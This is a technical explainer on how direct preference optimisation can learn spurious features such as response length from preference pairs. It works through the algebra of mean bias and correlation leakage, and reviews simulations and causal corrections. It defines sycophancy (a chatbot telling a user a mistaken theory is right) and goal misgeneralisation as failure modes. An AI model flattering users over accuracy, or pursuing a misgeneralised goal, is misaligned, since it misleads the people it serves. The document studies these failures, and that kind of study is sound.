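# Spurious correlations in direct preference optimisation: length bias, sycophancy and the limits of more data

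## How DPO learns from comparisons, and what makes a feature spurious

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains language models on comparisons between responses. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks one as the winner and the other as the loser. Training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. A spurious correlation arises when winners tend to share a property, such as length, that does not make a response better. Because the model learns which response is better only from the label, it can learn to favour that property in itself, and more pairs of the same sort may not correct this.

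Suppose a baker writes to a chatbot: "My sourdough came out dense. I think I didn't let it rise long enough. Is that it?" In one response, the chatbot confirms the guess, describes how an under-risen loaf looks inside, and explains how to test the dough with a finger next time. In the other, it blames the flour in a single line. The first response is better because it is correct and useful, but it is also longer and agrees with the baker.

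A model trained on a thousand pairs like this one could learn to favour accurate responses. It could equally learn to favour long responses, responses that side with the user, or some blend of these qualities. Each of these rules picks the right winner in all thousand pairs. They favour different responses only when a baker has a mistaken theory or asks a question that deserves one line.

### From comparisons to a loss

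To learn from pairs, a method needs some assumption about how labels relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its utility, and makes the chance that a judge prefers one response a logistic function of the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

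Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to use preference pairs, works in stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. They then fit a reward model, a second network that scores responses, so that its scores predict the labels. Finally they train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses with high scores, subject to a penalty for drifting from where it began:

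$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, meaning the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses, and the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is used because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without some constraint the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

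Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning are both unnecessary. Their argument starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, some algebra turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

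and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The term in $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide. So the best policy is $\pi_r$: the reference policy, with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

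$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference. It cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of each label in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and a developer can fit it by maximum likelihood like any other classifier. With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, the DPO loss is

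$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each of the two terms inside is an implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference policy's. Their difference is the margin. When training starts, the model and the reference policy are identical, so every margin is zero and the implied chance of each label is one half.

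A small $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference policy before the loss flattens out. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the margin is only 0.14, an implied preference of 53 per cent. An implied preference of 90 per cent takes a margin of about 2.2, which means that the odds of the winner against the loser must grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. With $\beta = 1$, a factor of nine would be enough. Because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens (the word-pieces in which models write), the larger factor requires only a modest change to each token. If the loser's probability stays the same, raising the probability of each token in a 200-token winner by about 12 per cent is enough.

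The size of each training step also depends on the margin. The gradient raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight near one for pairs the model currently ranks incorrectly and near zero for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The loss contains no information about why one response was preferred over the other.

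### DPO in open training pipelines

DPO spread because it needs only a file of preference pairs and a fairly ordinary training run. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, and most "aligned" open models had only been fine-tuned on examples. People didn't find data and settings that worked until about that autumn.

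DPO has since become a standard middle stage of training. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used 271,409 preference pairs for its 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for its 70-billion-parameter one. Another language model, GPT-4o, rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the winner, and the loser was chosen at random from those with lower averages. The recipe also divided each log-ratio by the length of the response, partly to counter a preference for longer responses.

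The institute kept the DPO stage in a later family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that are mostly automatic checks. In the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, DPO raised the score on the MATH benchmark from 65.1 to 79.6, and the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, from 21.8 to 43.3. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reused the same preference data for a model with a different architecture, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on pairs from the Olmo 3 reasoning model. Closed developers publish much less about how they train their models.

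Many of the pairs used to train Olmo 3 were labelled by which model wrote each response, which can create spurious correlations. For the reasoning model, the response from a large model (Qwen3 32B) always wins and the response from a much smaller one (Qwen3 0.6B) always loses, without anyone comparing the two. The idea, called delta learning, is that a clear gap in quality teaches more than two good responses do. It seems to work. Further imitation of the large model's answers made the Olmo model worse, while contrast with the small model's answers made it better. But any habit of the large model that the small one lacks now goes with winning, whether or not it has anything to do with quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) uses a dataset that mixes responses from several generators, which makes it harder for a model to learn the preference from spurious features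 alone.

### Responses as lists of features

To say exactly what a DPO model has learned, theorists replace the neural network with something simpler. In a log-linear model, a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$ describes each response: how accurate it is, how long, how far it agrees with the user, and so on. The model holds one weight per feature, and a response's probability is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top \phi(x,y))$. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, use this model for their analysis of DPO, with a reference policy of the same form and weights $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The log-ratio inside the implicit reward becomes a weighted sum of features, plus a term that cancels within the pair, and the loss on one pair shrinks to

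$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \tilde\theta^\top \Delta\phi\big), \qquad \tilde\theta = \theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}, \quad \Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$$

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. The inputs here are the differences between winner and loser.

If the winner in each sourdough pair leads by one unit on accuracy, length and agreement, then $\Delta\phi = (1,1,1)$ and the margin is $\beta$ times the sum of the three learned weights. A model with weights $(3,0,0)$, which uses only accuracy, therefore has the same loss as one with $(0,3,0)$, which uses only length. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to $\Delta\phi$, so weights that start at zero grow equally and end up at something like $(1,1,1)$. In a new pair, the accurate response might be short and contradict the user, while the wrong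 one is long and agreeable. The accurate response's features minus the wrong one's are then $(1,-1,-1)$, so the margin is negative and the model ranks the wrong response higher.

Real datasets are less uniform. They include short winners and winners that contradict the user, and these pairs make the features' weights diverge. Moya and colleagues prove that, under conditions they specify, some weight on length and agreement generally remains even with unlimited data. A real language model also has no tidy list of features, so experiments are needed to show how much of the log-linear analysis carries over to one.

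The analysis separates causal features, which determine how good a response is, from spurious features, which correlate with winning in the training data but do not make a response better. Moya and colleagues formalise this distinction with an invariance assumption, under which human preferences do not change when only the spurious features of a response change and the causal ones stay fixed. In the log-linear model, the true weights on the spurious features are therefore zero, so any weight that training puts on them is a mistake.

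The assumption makes most sense if "human preferences" means true preferences, or what people would choose if they judged only by what makes a response good. Annotators' labels are a record of those preferences, sometimes a poor one. For example, the same paper counts as spurious the length that annotators favour "at fixed content quality", but if annotators do favour it, changing the length changes their labels.

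Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. Length is useful in a long mathematical derivation, and Ettinger and colleagues note that this is true of reasoning tasks generally, but it is a nuisance in a reply to a simple question. Calling length spurious means that someone has already accounted for the content that extra words can add.

Three failures come up repeatedly in work on this subject. *Length bias* is a tendency to favour longer responses more than their quality warrants. A model with this bias pads a one-line answer to four paragraphs, or scores the padded version higher.

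*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic chatbot tells the baker that the mistaken theory is right.

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when a system pursues a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it in new situations. This is a more serious worry than ordinary error because the system keeps its skills and uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

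### Wrong labels, reliance and harm

Discussions of these failures often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the labels are wrong, whether the model relies on the wrong feature, and whether that reliance does harm once the model is in use.

A label is wrong when the winner is not the better response. In the sourdough data every label is right, yet the model still learns to favour length and agreement. Wrong labels, however, do not always teach a bias. If an annotator clicks the wrong button at random one time in twenty, the errors weaken the signal from every feature alike. Annotators who like long answers make errors that all favour length, which teaches the model length bias directly. Longer responses can usually win whether annotators have this preference or are perfectly accurate, so the number of long winners does not show whether the labels are wrong.

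Reliance is a property of the trained model, and the direct way to test for it is to change only the suspect feature. For example, one can pad a response without adding content and check whether its implicit reward rises. High accuracy on new pairs from the same source is not evidence against reliance, because the spurious feature also helps predict those labels.

Moya and colleagues call spurious learning benign so long as the spurious features keep the same statistics at deployment as in training, and find that it does damage only when those statistics shift in an unfavourable direction. If every baker who writes in has guessed correctly, for example, a habit of agreeing does not reduce accuracy. But their result concerns how well a model scores pairs of responses it is given, and a chatbot writes its own. In the log-linear model, a positive learned weight on length makes longer responses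 more likely, so the chatbot's answers can grow longer as soon as training ends, even if the users and their questions stay the same.

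## The population solution: two sources of spurious weight

When every winner leads equally on accuracy, length and agreement, as in the sourdough pairs, the data cannot show which of the three matters. Even with plenty of more varied pairs, a log-linear DPO model generally does not learn that only accuracy matters. A proof by Moya and colleagues, in a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, explains why.

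The theorem describes the population optimum, meaning the weights that training would reach with unlimited data from the training distribution. In a small sample, length can gain weight because it happens to correlate with winning. Unlimited data removes such chance correlations, so any weight that remains on length comes from the distribution itself.

The result depends on two averages over preference pairs:

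$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

The vector $\mu$ holds the winner's average lead over the loser on each feature. An entry of 0.2 for length means that winners are on average 0.2 units longer than losers. The second-moment matrix $\Sigma$ holds the average product of the leads on each pair of features. Its diagonal entries are the average squared leads, and an off-diagonal entry is positive when leads on two features tend to go together.

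The labels affect $\mu$ but not $\Sigma$, which depends only on which responses the dataset pairs. Swapping the winner and the loser in a pair flips the sign of every entry in $\Delta\phi$, which leaves the product of any two entries unchanged.

### From the first gradient step to the equilibrium

For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is $-\beta\, w\, \Delta\phi$, where $w = 1 - \sigma(\beta\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Before training, $w$ is one half for every pair, so the average gradient is $-\frac{\beta}{2}\mu$ and the first step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to $\mu$. If winners are longer on average, length gains weight immediately, and as fast as a causal feature with the same average difference between winner and loser. The spurious part of $\mu$ is $\mu_s$, and Moya and colleagues call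 it mean spurious bias when it is nonzero.

An early push need not last, because later steps could reverse it. To find where training ends up, the paper replaces the logistic curve with its tangent at zero, $\sigma(z) \approx \frac12 + \frac{z}{4}$. Then $w \approx \frac12 - \frac{\beta}{4}\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$, and averaging over all pairs gives

$$\nabla L(\theta) \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\tilde\theta$$

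The term in $\mu$ is a constant push. The term in $\Sigma$ grows with the weights and opposes the push, since a pair that the model already ranks correctly needs less correction. Training comes to rest where the two balance:

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

This is the equation of an ordinary regression. For a small margin $z$, the DPO loss on a pair is roughly $\log 2 - \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z^2}{8}$, which equals $\frac{(z-2)^2}{8}$ plus a constant. Linearised DPO therefore finds the weighted sum of features that is closest to 2 across all pairs in the least-squares sense, and correlated features behave as correlated predictors do in any regression.

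The equation has exactly one solution if $\Sigma$ is positive definite, which means that every combination of features differs between winner and loser in at least some pairs. This is not true of the sourdough data, where all three leads are always 1, so any three weights that add up to $2/\beta$ satisfy the equation. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the researchers summarising their paper, states the condition more simply: no combination of spurious features may correlate perfectly with any combination of causal ones. The post also concludes that spurious features get some weight even with unlimited data and labels that never favour the worse response.

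### Mean bias and leakage

Sorting the features into causal ones (c) and spurious ones (s) splits the equilibrium into two sets of equations:

$$\Sigma_{cc}\tilde\theta_c^\star + \Sigma_{cs}\tilde\theta_s^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\mu_c, \qquad \Sigma_{sc}\tilde\theta_c^\star + \Sigma_{ss}\tilde\theta_s^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\mu_s$$

The block $\Sigma_{sc}$ holds the average products of spurious and causal leads, and $\Sigma_{cs}$ is its transpose. Unless these blocks are zero, the weight on length depends on the weight on accuracy, and the other way round. Solving for the spurious weights gives the formula in the paper (with $K$ as shorthand for a product that occurs twice):

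$$\tilde\theta_s^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma_{ss}^{-1}\Big[\underbrace{(I + K\,\Sigma_{cs}\Sigma_{ss}^{-1})\,\mu_s}_{\text{mean bias}} \;-\; \underbrace{K\mu_c}_{\text{correlation leakage}}\Big], \qquad K = \Sigma_{sc}\,(\Sigma_{cc} - \Sigma_{cs}\Sigma_{ss}^{-1}\Sigma_{sc})^{-1}$$

The mean-bias term comes from how much more of the spurious features winners have than losers, on average, and the leakage term comes from the correlation between spurious and causal features. Moya and colleagues describe leakage as weight meant for causal features that ends up on spurious ones, and note that it can occur even when winners have no more of the spurious feature than losers.

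Their theorem states that if $\Sigma$ is positive definite and either $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{sc}$ is nonzero, then the spurious weights are generically nonzero. "Generically" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, much as two numbers picked at random from a continuous range are almost never equal.

The proof has two cases. When $\mu_s$ is nonzero, the mean-bias term is also nonzero, because the matrix that multiplies $\mu_s$ is invertible. The spurious weights are then zero only if leakage exactly cancels mean bias. When $\mu_s$ is zero, only leakage remains, and it vanishes only if $\mu_c$ lies in a particular lower-dimensional subspace.

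The theorem gives neither the size of the spurious weights nor their sign. For those one needs the formula, which is hard to read because $\mu_s$ sits inside a nested product. Eliminating the causal weights first, instead of the spurious ones, gives the same quantity in a simpler form:

$$\tilde\theta_s^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,S^{-1}\big(\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\mu_c\big), \qquad S = \Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\Sigma_{cs}$$

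The product $\Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}$ contains the coefficients from regressing spurious leads on causal leads. If a response with a one-unit lead in accuracy tends to be 0.8 units longer, the coefficient is 0.8. Multiplying it by the winners' average lead in accuracy gives the extra length we would expect winners to have just because they are more accurate. The bracket subtracts this from the extra length winners actually have, leaving the part of their lead in the spurious feature that their quality doesn't predict.

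$S$ is the average square of the same surplus. With a single spurious feature, the weight is therefore $2/\beta$ times the average surplus, divided by $S$. When length can be predicted almost exactly from accuracy, $S$ is small, and even a slight average surplus can produce a large weight.

### Accuracy and length in numbers

Take one causal feature, accuracy, and one spurious feature, length. Choose the units so that each has a second moment of 1, let the correlation between the two leads be 0.8, and set $\beta = 1$. (Strictly, 0.8 is the average product of the leads. The ordinary correlation, which first subtracts the means, differs from it by less than 0.02 in the cases below.)

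Suppose winners lead by 0.2 on both features, so that $\mu = (0.2, 0.2)$. Their lead in accuracy predicts a lead in length of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, which leaves a surplus of 0.04. Since $S = 1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, the weight on length is $2 \times 0.04 / 0.36 = 0.22$. The two features are interchangeable in this dataset, so the weight on accuracy is also 0.22. A model without access to length would put 0.40 on accuracy.

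Now suppose that, on average, winners are still more accurate than losers but equally long, so that $\mu = (0.2, 0)$. Accuracy still predicts a lead in length of 0.16, but the actual lead is zero, so the surplus is $-0.16$. The weight on length is then $-0.89$, and the weight on accuracy rises to 1.11.

| Correlation | Winners' lead in length | Mean-bias term | Leakage term | Weight on length | Weight on accuracy |
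|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.11 | −0.89 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.89 | −0.89 | 1.11 |

When length is positively correlated with accuracy and winners are the more accurate responses, leakage from a single causal feature to a single spurious one always lowers the spurious weight. The negative weight is surprising because "leakage" suggests that length should gain some of the credit due to accuracy. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original paper, encourages this reading by saying that spurious differences "inherit" the predictive signal of the causal ones.

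This is because a regression weight reflects what a feature adds when the other features stay fixed. Winners in the last dataset are more accurate than losers but not longer, even though accurate responses tend to be long. In the linear fit, the shorter of two equally accurate responses is therefore more likely to have won, and a model that minimises the loss uses this correlation.

The same effect develops step by step in training. The first gradient step raises only the weight on accuracy, because winners and losers are equally long on average. The model now correctly ranks the pairs in which the winner is much more accurate. Those winners are mostly long, and their pairs now count for less in the gradient. The pairs that the model ranks wrongly count for more, and in most of them the winner is the shorter response. With this weighting, winners are shorter than losers on average, so the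 weight on length turns negative. The negative weight shrinks the margins of the long, accurate winners, and the weight on accuracy rises further to compensate. Statisticians call it suppression when a predictor that is useless by itself improves the fit by correcting another one.

In the middle row of the table, leakage offsets most of the mean bias, and it would offset all of it if winners led by exactly 0.16 on length. The average leads are the same in the top two rows, but raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 cuts the weight on length from 0.40 to 0.22. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* says that spurious features get a high weight whenever their correlations with true value are strong. That is a fair summary if a strong correlation also gives winners a much larger lead on the spurious feature than their quality predicts. But in this example, a correlation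 between the features themselves lowers the weight.

A negative weight on length is still a failure, because a model that penalises long responses will serve users badly when the right answer takes four paragraphs. In the follow-up, Moya and colleagues measure spurious reliance by squaring the spurious part of the margin and averaging it over pairs, so contributions of either sign count. By that measure, reliance on length is about 0.05 in the middle row and 0.79 in the bottom row, sixteen times as much, even though winners and losers in the bottom row are equally long on average. A developer who checked only whether winners tended to be longer would have passed the bottom-row dataset as unbiased.

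### Small margins and the curvature correction

The formula approximates the logistic curve by its tangent, which is accurate only when margins stay well below 1 in size, a range Moya and colleagues call the local regime. Margins are small early in training, when the model has barely moved from the reference policy, and for pairs where the model is nearly indifferent between the two responses. They report that the tangent differs from the curve by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1 and by less than 0.12 for margins up to 2.

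Under the tangent approximation, a pair has no influence at a margin of 2, and beyond 2 its gradient pushes the margin back down. The true loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but more and more slowly.

A small $\beta$ does not keep training in the local regime at the equilibrium. Margins are proportional to $\beta$, but the weights are proportional to $1/\beta$, so the two effects cancel and the average squared margin is $4\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which depends only on the data. A developer can keep margins small by stopping early or by capping the size of the weights, both of which the paper mentions, but training may then end before it reaches the equilibrium.

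For the two datasets with a correlation of 0.8, the typical (root-mean-square) margins are 0.42 and 0.67, small enough for the tangent to be an adequate approximation. The margins are small because the labels are noisy. If the leads follow a normal distribution, about four in ten winners in these datasets are less accurate than the responses they beat. Under the same assumption, a typical margin of 1 corresponds to features that identify the winner only about 72 per cent of the time. A model fully trained on preference data in which the winner is usually obvious will therefore leave the local regime.

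Outside it, the formula underestimates the weights. The restoring pull depends on the slope of the logistic curve, which is 1/4 at zero and smaller everywhere else. With a weaker pull, the weights grow further before they balance the push. Moya and colleagues correct for this by averaging the actual slope over all pairs at the trained solution:

$$\zeta = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))\big], \qquad \tilde\theta_{\text{corr}} = \frac{1/4}{\zeta}\,\tilde\theta_{\text{lin}}$$

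Here $z$ is the trained model's margin on each pair, and $\tilde\theta_{\text{lin}}$ is the solution of the linearised equation. The correction would multiply the weights by about 1.3 if every margin were 1 in size, and by about 2.4 if every margin were 2 in size.

The correction multiplies every weight by the same number, so it can fix the overall scale of a prediction but not a wrong sign or a wrong ratio between the weights on length and accuracy. It also needs the trained model's margins, so it can only be applied after training. This makes it useful for checking why the simple formula is wrong, but weaker than a forecast made in advance.

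### Predicted and learned weights in simulation

Moya and colleagues test the formula on log-linear models with five causal and five spurious features. They train each model on 10,000 pairs for 15,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, with $\beta = 0.5$, and repeat each set-up with 30 random seeds. At every step they record the largest margin among a fixed set of 1,000 pairs to check whether training has left the local regime. They then compare the norm (length) of the learned spurious weight vector with the norm that the formula predicts, for three ways of generating the data.

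The simplest set-up has no annotator. The researchers draw the differences between winner and loser directly from a normal distribution with a nonzero mean, so they choose $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by hand. The largest margin stays below 1 throughout, and the learned norm rises to within sampling variation of the predicted value.

Another set-up adds an annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model and looks only at the causal features, while the spurious features correlate with the causal ones. Margins grow past 1 during training. The spurious norm overshoots, then falls, but finishes above the prediction. The paper attributes the mismatch to the departure from the local regime. Sampling noise may also contribute, since random errors in five weights would produce a positive norm even if every true weight were zero.

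In the remaining set-up, all the features are independent and the annotator uses both kinds of feature. Margins go well beyond the local regime. The simple formula predicts too small a norm, while the corrected formula recovers the learned norm. In separate runs with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the corrected formula is again accurate throughout, while the simple formula underestimates the spurious weights by an amount that more data would not remove.

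These results are good evidence that the algebra is right and that the tangent fails where expected. They are much weaker evidence that accurate labels produce spurious weight. Prediction and outcome agree in two set-ups. In one, the researchers put a spurious lead into the data themselves. In the other, the annotator cares about the "spurious" features, which breaks the paper's invariance assumption, and a model that gives those features weight is reproducing the annotator's preferences correctly. The formula does not match the outcome in the set-up closest to the theorem, where the annotator judges only by the causal features. The simulations also report only the norms of the weights, not their direction, so they do not show whether leakage is negative, as the formula implies.

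### The same algebra for reward models

The reward model in RLHF learns from the same kind of pairs. If its score is a weighted sum of features, its loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\theta^\top\Delta\phi)$. Moya and colleagues point out that this is the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy whose weights are all zero. The same derivation therefore shows that the reward model's weights are $2\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

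DPO produces weights of $\frac{2}{\beta}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and the implicit reward multiplies them by $\beta$, which gives $2\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ again. So a DPO model's implicit reward and a separate reward model put the same weight on length for any $\beta$. Optimising a policy against that reward model with the usual KL penalty therefore gives the same policy as DPO, so in the linear theory, switching from DPO to RLHF on the same pairs does not reduce spurious weight. A smaller $\beta$ does, however, make the policy favour long responses more strongly for the same bias in the reward.

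A reward model's weights are its whole scoring rule, whereas DPO's weights are changes from the reference policy. If the fine-tuned model already tends to write at length, that tendency is part of $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, which the theorem does not cover. DPO could therefore put zero weight on length, in the theorem's sense, and still leave the model as verbose as before.

The paper also includes a small simulation of reward learning, with three causal features, one spurious feature and five items to compare. The reward model learns a nonzero spurious weight, and more samples do not remove it. But the spurious feature differs in only one of the three comparisons between unequal items, and one causal feature also differs only in that comparison, by the same amount. No number of these comparisons could separate the two features, so $\Sigma$ is not positive definite and the theorem does not apply.

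## When the population result holds and when it does not

Moya and colleagues prove that spurious weights are "generically" non-zero, meaning that any exceptions have measure zero. Those exceptions still matter, because one of the simplest assumptions about preference data produces one. If people judge responses by quality alone, and the learner has access to the same qualities, DPO adds no weight to length, however strongly length correlates with accuracy.

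### Judges who care only about quality

Suppose labels follow a Bradley–Terry model whose utility depends only on causal features. Its true weights are $\theta^\dagger = (\theta^\dagger_c, 0)$, and the probability that one response beats another is $\sigma(\theta^{\dagger\top}D)$, where $D$ is the difference between their features. A log-linear DPO model assigns this event probability $\sigma(\beta\tilde\theta^\top D)$. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the two probabilities agree on every pair. They agree at $\tilde\theta = \theta^\dagger/\beta$ and, if $\Sigma$ is positive definite, nowhere else. The spurious entries of $\theta^\dagger$ are zero, so training adds nothing to the spurious weights. This argument does not use the tangent approximation, so it holds for margins of any size.

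Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove more generally that, of the implicit rewards a policy can represent, DPO with unlimited data finds the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. They measure closeness by KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the policy can represent the true reward, DPO recovers it.

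The linearised equilibrium gives the same answer. For a pair that differs by $D$, the winner-minus-loser vector is $D$ with probability $\sigma(\theta^{\dagger\top}D)$ and $-D$ otherwise. For small differences in utility its average is therefore about $\frac12(\theta^{\dagger\top}D)\,D$, and averaging over pairs gives

$$\mu \approx \tfrac12\,\Sigma\,\theta^\dagger, \qquad \tilde\theta^\star = \tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu \approx \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\theta^\dagger$$

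Preferred responses are longer than rejected ones by exactly as much as their accuracy predicts, so mean bias and leakage cancel. Moya and colleagues do not include this calculation, and they mention exact cancellation only as a special case that does not occur with generic data.

Suppose again that accuracy and length have second moments of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that $\beta = 1$. If judges put a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and none on length, then $\mu = \frac12(0.4,\ 0.8 \times 0.4) = (0.2, 0.16)$. The mean-bias term of 0.89 and the leakage term of −0.89 cancel, and the learned weights are $(0.4, 0)$.

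The theorem is still correct, but the term "generically" in it assumes that $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ vary independently, and under these labels they can't. Once $\Sigma$ and the judges' weight on accuracy are fixed, the lead on length has to be 0.16. The paper's invariance assumption, which sets the true spurious weights to zero, points towards this case. Moya and colleagues note that their theory does not require Bradley–Terry labels, and the algebra holds for any $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. But dropping Bradley–Terry labels does not by itself produce spurious weight. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, $\mu$ is proportional to $\Sigma\theta^\dagger$ for any judge who responds only to causal utility, and the formula still gives zero spurious weight.

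A raw difference in length between winners and losers is therefore poor evidence of bias. If judges slightly favoured length, with weights of $(0.4, 0.1)$, the gap would be 0.21 instead of 0.16, and accuracy alone would account for 0.19 of it.

When training adds no weight to length, the trained policy still keeps the reference policy's verbosity. Its average response may grow longer, because training favours accurate responses, which tend to be long.

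The next table changes one condition of the example at a time. All the weights come from the tangent approximation.

| Change to the example | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0 |
| Judges also reward length | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Half the variation in measured accuracy is noise | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Judges also reward clarity, for which the learner has no feature | 0.27 | 0.17 |
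| Length always equals accuracy | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The norm of the weights cannot exceed 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Training ends when the weight on length peaks | 0.23 | 0.14 |

### Judges who respond to length

When judges give length a weight of 0.1, DPO learns a weight of 0.1. The invariance assumption excludes such judges, but Moya and colleagues include them in two of the three set-ups they use to check their formula.

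One is BT_full, the set-up whose annotator uses both kinds of feature. The other is no_BT, which has no annotator, only winner-minus-loser differences drawn from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and covariance $C$. But a Bradley–Terry judge could have produced exactly the same data. For a pair that differs by $D$, the odds that the winner leads by $D$ rather than by $-D$ are the ratio of the density at those two points, which gives

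$$P(\text{winner leads by } D) = \sigma\big(2\,m^\top C^{-1} D\big)$$

This implied judge has weights $2C^{-1}m$, and some of that weight falls on spurious features unless $m$ is chosen carefully. So the close match between the formula and the outcome in no_BT is another case of DPO learning the reward implied by the labels.

The same reasoning changes the interpretation of the earlier dataset, in which winners were more accurate than losers but not longer, and DPO learned a weight of −0.89 on length. A judge who valued accuracy and penalised length would produce such data, so the negative weight that appears in the formula as leakage may reflect the judge's dislike of long answers.

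Judges' standards can also vary with context. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies confounders, which are background factors that influence both the data and the labels. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, the annotators' task shaped both the prompts they wrote and the responses they preferred. In SHP, which covers 18 Reddit communities, the community influences the questions, the answers and the votes that serve as labels. Le and colleagues credit an earlier causal account by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) with drawing attention to such confounding, but say it offered no scalable correction.

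A confounder that both responses share cancels when the model takes their difference, so it cannot add weight to a feature by itself. It causes errors when it changes how much a feature counts towards preference. For example, if formality has a weight of 1 in one community and 0 in another, a model that ignores community and is trained on equal numbers of similar pairs from each will learn a weight of about 0.5, which is wrong for both.

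Le and colleagues correct for this with backdoor adjustment, a standard tool of causal inference:

$$p\big(L \mid do(x, y_1, y_2)\big) = \sum_u p(L \mid x, y_1, y_2, u)\; p(u)$$

Here $L$ is the label, $u$ is the context, and $do$ means that someone sets the prompt and responses by intervention. The formula weights each context by its overall frequency, whereas ordinary DPO implicitly weights it by its frequency among similar examples. The formula gives the right answer only if the data include every confounder that matters.

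Their algorithm follows this formula less closely. It inserts each context in turn into the prompt but keeps the winner from the original context. This trains the model to give the same ranking whatever the context, without estimating how another community would have voted.

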